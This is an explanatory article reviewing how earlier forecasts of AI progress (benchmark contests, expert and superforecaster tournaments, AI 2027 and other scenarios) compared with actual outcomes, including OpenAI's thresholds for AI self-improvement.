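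OpenAI rates its models for "AI self-improvement" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level when, compared with 2024, it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. The Critical level requires fully automated AI research. OpenAI also defines that level by its results, as a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic is three times the earlier pace, well short of that fivefold speedup.

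In its November survey, OpenAI asked researchers to make nearly the same comparison as the one in the High level, and 27 of 28 preferred the newest model to the engineer. This suggests that the model's users think it meets the standard. But the respondents work for the company that built the model and decides its rating. Their preference also doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

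## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet. But enough shorter-range forecasts of AI progress have come due to compare extrapolation with expert judgement.

### The contest that began in 2021

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities. For each benchmark, they gave a range of likely scores for 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

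| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | High-school competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until June 2025, but one came three years earlier. Steinhardt had thought even their forecast was surprisingly high. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3%.

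The abstract of *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes progress on the MATH benchmark as "much faster than predicted". Nearly all of that progress came from one model, Minerva, and Google published its result on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

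Steinhardt later cited Minerva as a reason to prefer first-order forecasts, but MATH is weaker support for extrapolation than it seems. The benchmark was only a few months old in August 2021, so forecasters had no trend over time to extend. Its creators had measured how scores rose with model size, but extrapolating from those gains would also have failed to predict Minerva's result. The gains were so small that the creators thought substantial progress would need better algorithms.

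A year later there was a trend to extrapolate, and Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the actual MATH score was 69.6%. Extending the trend in a straight line gave 85.1%, and extending it in log-odds gave about 88%, so both were at least 15 points too high. The forecast that assumed a slowdown, 71%, was less than two points too high.

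The contest rules affected that result. One technique available by the deadline added about 10 points, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. The rules also excluded calculators. In August 2023, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, almost exactly matching the straight-line forecast.

GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, well above Hypermind's July 2022 median forecast of 72.5% and again far outside its range. Steinhardt had objected at the time that just combining two existing methods should give about 74%. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by AI experts from another tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. The rankings for Metaculus and Steinhardt were based on only two questions.

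### Forecasters against simple formulas

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* has the most direct comparison of methods. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. By the time of the institute's analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

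That is a good result for extrapolation, though it isn't mainly about AI. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks, where the forecasters' main error was to expect too little progress.

| What AI systems achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
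|---|---|---|
| The MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low AI forecasts therefore don't reflect a general habit of underestimating technology.

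Experts underestimated AI again in late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert surveyed expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

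A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so the reader thought the advance was smaller than the scores suggested. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is above the experts' forecast for 2026, so that forecast was probably too low. It is less clear that AI had already reached the level the experts expected in 2030, because later sets may be harder.

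A more optimistic group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals the baseline set by human experts.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Actual |
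|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI suspects that forecasters got Cybench wrong partly because some judged the tasks hard without extending the trend. Many did extrapolate revenue, but they assumed it would double or triple each year, and the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion, because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

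Extrapolation can fail much more badly if the forecaster measures the wrong trend. A comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on Cotra's 2020 model, which put transformative AI around 2050. Cotra got spending and hardware prices roughly right, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. Over a decade, algorithms would become 14 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the actual one. Her 30% figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an old image-recognition system for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

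### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030, scored in late 2026

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast of GPT2030 still has more than three years left. AI has already reached the mathematical ability he described, sooner than he expected, but his other predictions are harder to score.

| Property | Forecast for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman | Partly met |
| Hacking | Superhuman | At least partly met |
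| Working speed | 5 times human speed | Probably met, on tasks that models can do |
| Parallel copies | Enough computation for 1.8 million years of work | Not yet testable |
| Shared learning | 2,500 human years a day | Not yet testable |

He based the coding forecast on self-contained problems, which models now solve very well. But Naam finds that models fail much more often on real tasks inside AI companies, so "superhuman" would overstate their ability in software engineering as a whole.

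The Cybench score of 82% comes from tasks set for professional hacking competitions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged early in 2026 that AI was very good at helping human hackers, but that its ability to hack alone was unclear. Both the score and this judgment predate the strongest models of 2026, so the hacking forecast may already have come true.

METR reports that when AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Steinhardt measured speed in words per minute, but the time taken to finish a task is closer to what an employer would care about. Speed varies by task, however. Cotra notes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that Anthropic's Fable took about 50 hours to finish the video game Pokémon FireRed, close to the time a ten-year-old might need.

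To score the number of parallel copies, one would need to know how large the leading models are and how much computation companies used to train them. Steinhardt's own method gives a rough idea. Epoch AI's projections imply that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 10²⁶ operations, or 320 times as many as GPT-3. If there were no shortage of data, that budget would pay for

3,400 × √320 × 4 ≈ 240,000 years

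of work at human speed. That is below the 400,000 years at the bottom of his range for 2030, but the figure should roughly double each year if training runs keep growing at their usual rate. The AI Futures Project was itself very unsure whether any company had yet trained a model with much more computation than GPT-4.5. For comparison, the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem ran for 88 hours, which adds up to only about 100 years.

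Steinhardt's forecast of shared learning is the furthest from being tested. Companies often retrain their models on new data, but he meant copies of a model that pool what they learn from users every day. In 2025, one forecaster expected a small model as good as GPT-4 to learn continuously from use within six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, by Jessica Taylor, marks that forecast as false.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

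The AI 2027 scenario made numerical predictions, which its authors graded in early 2026. They estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

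The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they did not want those to dominate. This gave 58% to 66%, whereas averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also found an error in a time-horizon chart they had published. Horizons were growing at 66% of the pace on that chart, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario.

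In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The update also acknowledged misses that the percentages don't include. For example, the scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update reported no sign of that.

AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind the scenario in both gradings. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead, based on METR's report on Anthropic. They had been relying on poor estimates, and METR gave them a very different one. No one thinks the effect itself changed that much in three months.

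Mowshowitz writes that Kokotajlo gave this acceleration about a 4% chance, though the original figure was less than 4% and came from the AI Futures Model with his inputs. If METR is right, that model badly underestimated the pace of AI, even though the people behind it are often accused of exaggerating it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

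It is too early to say whether AI 2027 was right about 2027. The Independent reported in January 2026 that AI 2027 had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, which made the original scenario look premature. It moved the date earlier again in November, but neither revision counts as an outcome.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Most predictions about 2025 in Taylor's collection overestimated AI. In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marks as false in any sense that matters. A popular commentator thought Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all office jobs after six more months of improvement. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic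 questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.

Gary Marcus made a more accurate forecast. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would complete more than four of a list of tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on, and none did.

Some forecasts are too early by only months. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

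The forecasts in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have a mixed record. *How did Leo do* considers the growth of abilities on track and revenue his clearest miss, since he forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the actual figure was $60 billion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* adds that he was wrong to expect freely available models to fall behind, since the best Chinese ones were three to six months behind the leaders. His forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is still open.

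Forecasts about practical work have held up differently from forecasts about mathematics. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by December, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad and produced mathematics that she thought good enough for a leading journal. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. She judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by December, so three in seven months is also close to what she should have expected.

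### How far the record reaches

The record contains fewer independent tests than forecasts, because several contests used the same benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and one model, Minerva, caused much of the surprise. Forecasters also read one another's work, and some in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's blog.

People also remember the forecasts that came true. In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten says could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Other scenarios from that year may have been just as careful but completely wrong, and people have little reason to reread them. Taylor's collection has the opposite bias, because people who expect little to happen in the next year seldom make memorable predictions.

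The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, grades every prediction it makes. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. But a success rate of 48% means little unless we know how likely each event was, since anyone can raise their rate by making safer predictions.

Most of these forecasts covered only the next one to three years, and their accuracy has not shown whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about what benchmark scores meant, even though both could predict the next year's scores.

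That disagreement matters most for AI research. The 421 forecasters were almost exactly right about scores on RE-Bench, which METR designed to track the automation of that research. But Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Correctly predicting the score therefore didn't mean predicting that AI could do the research.
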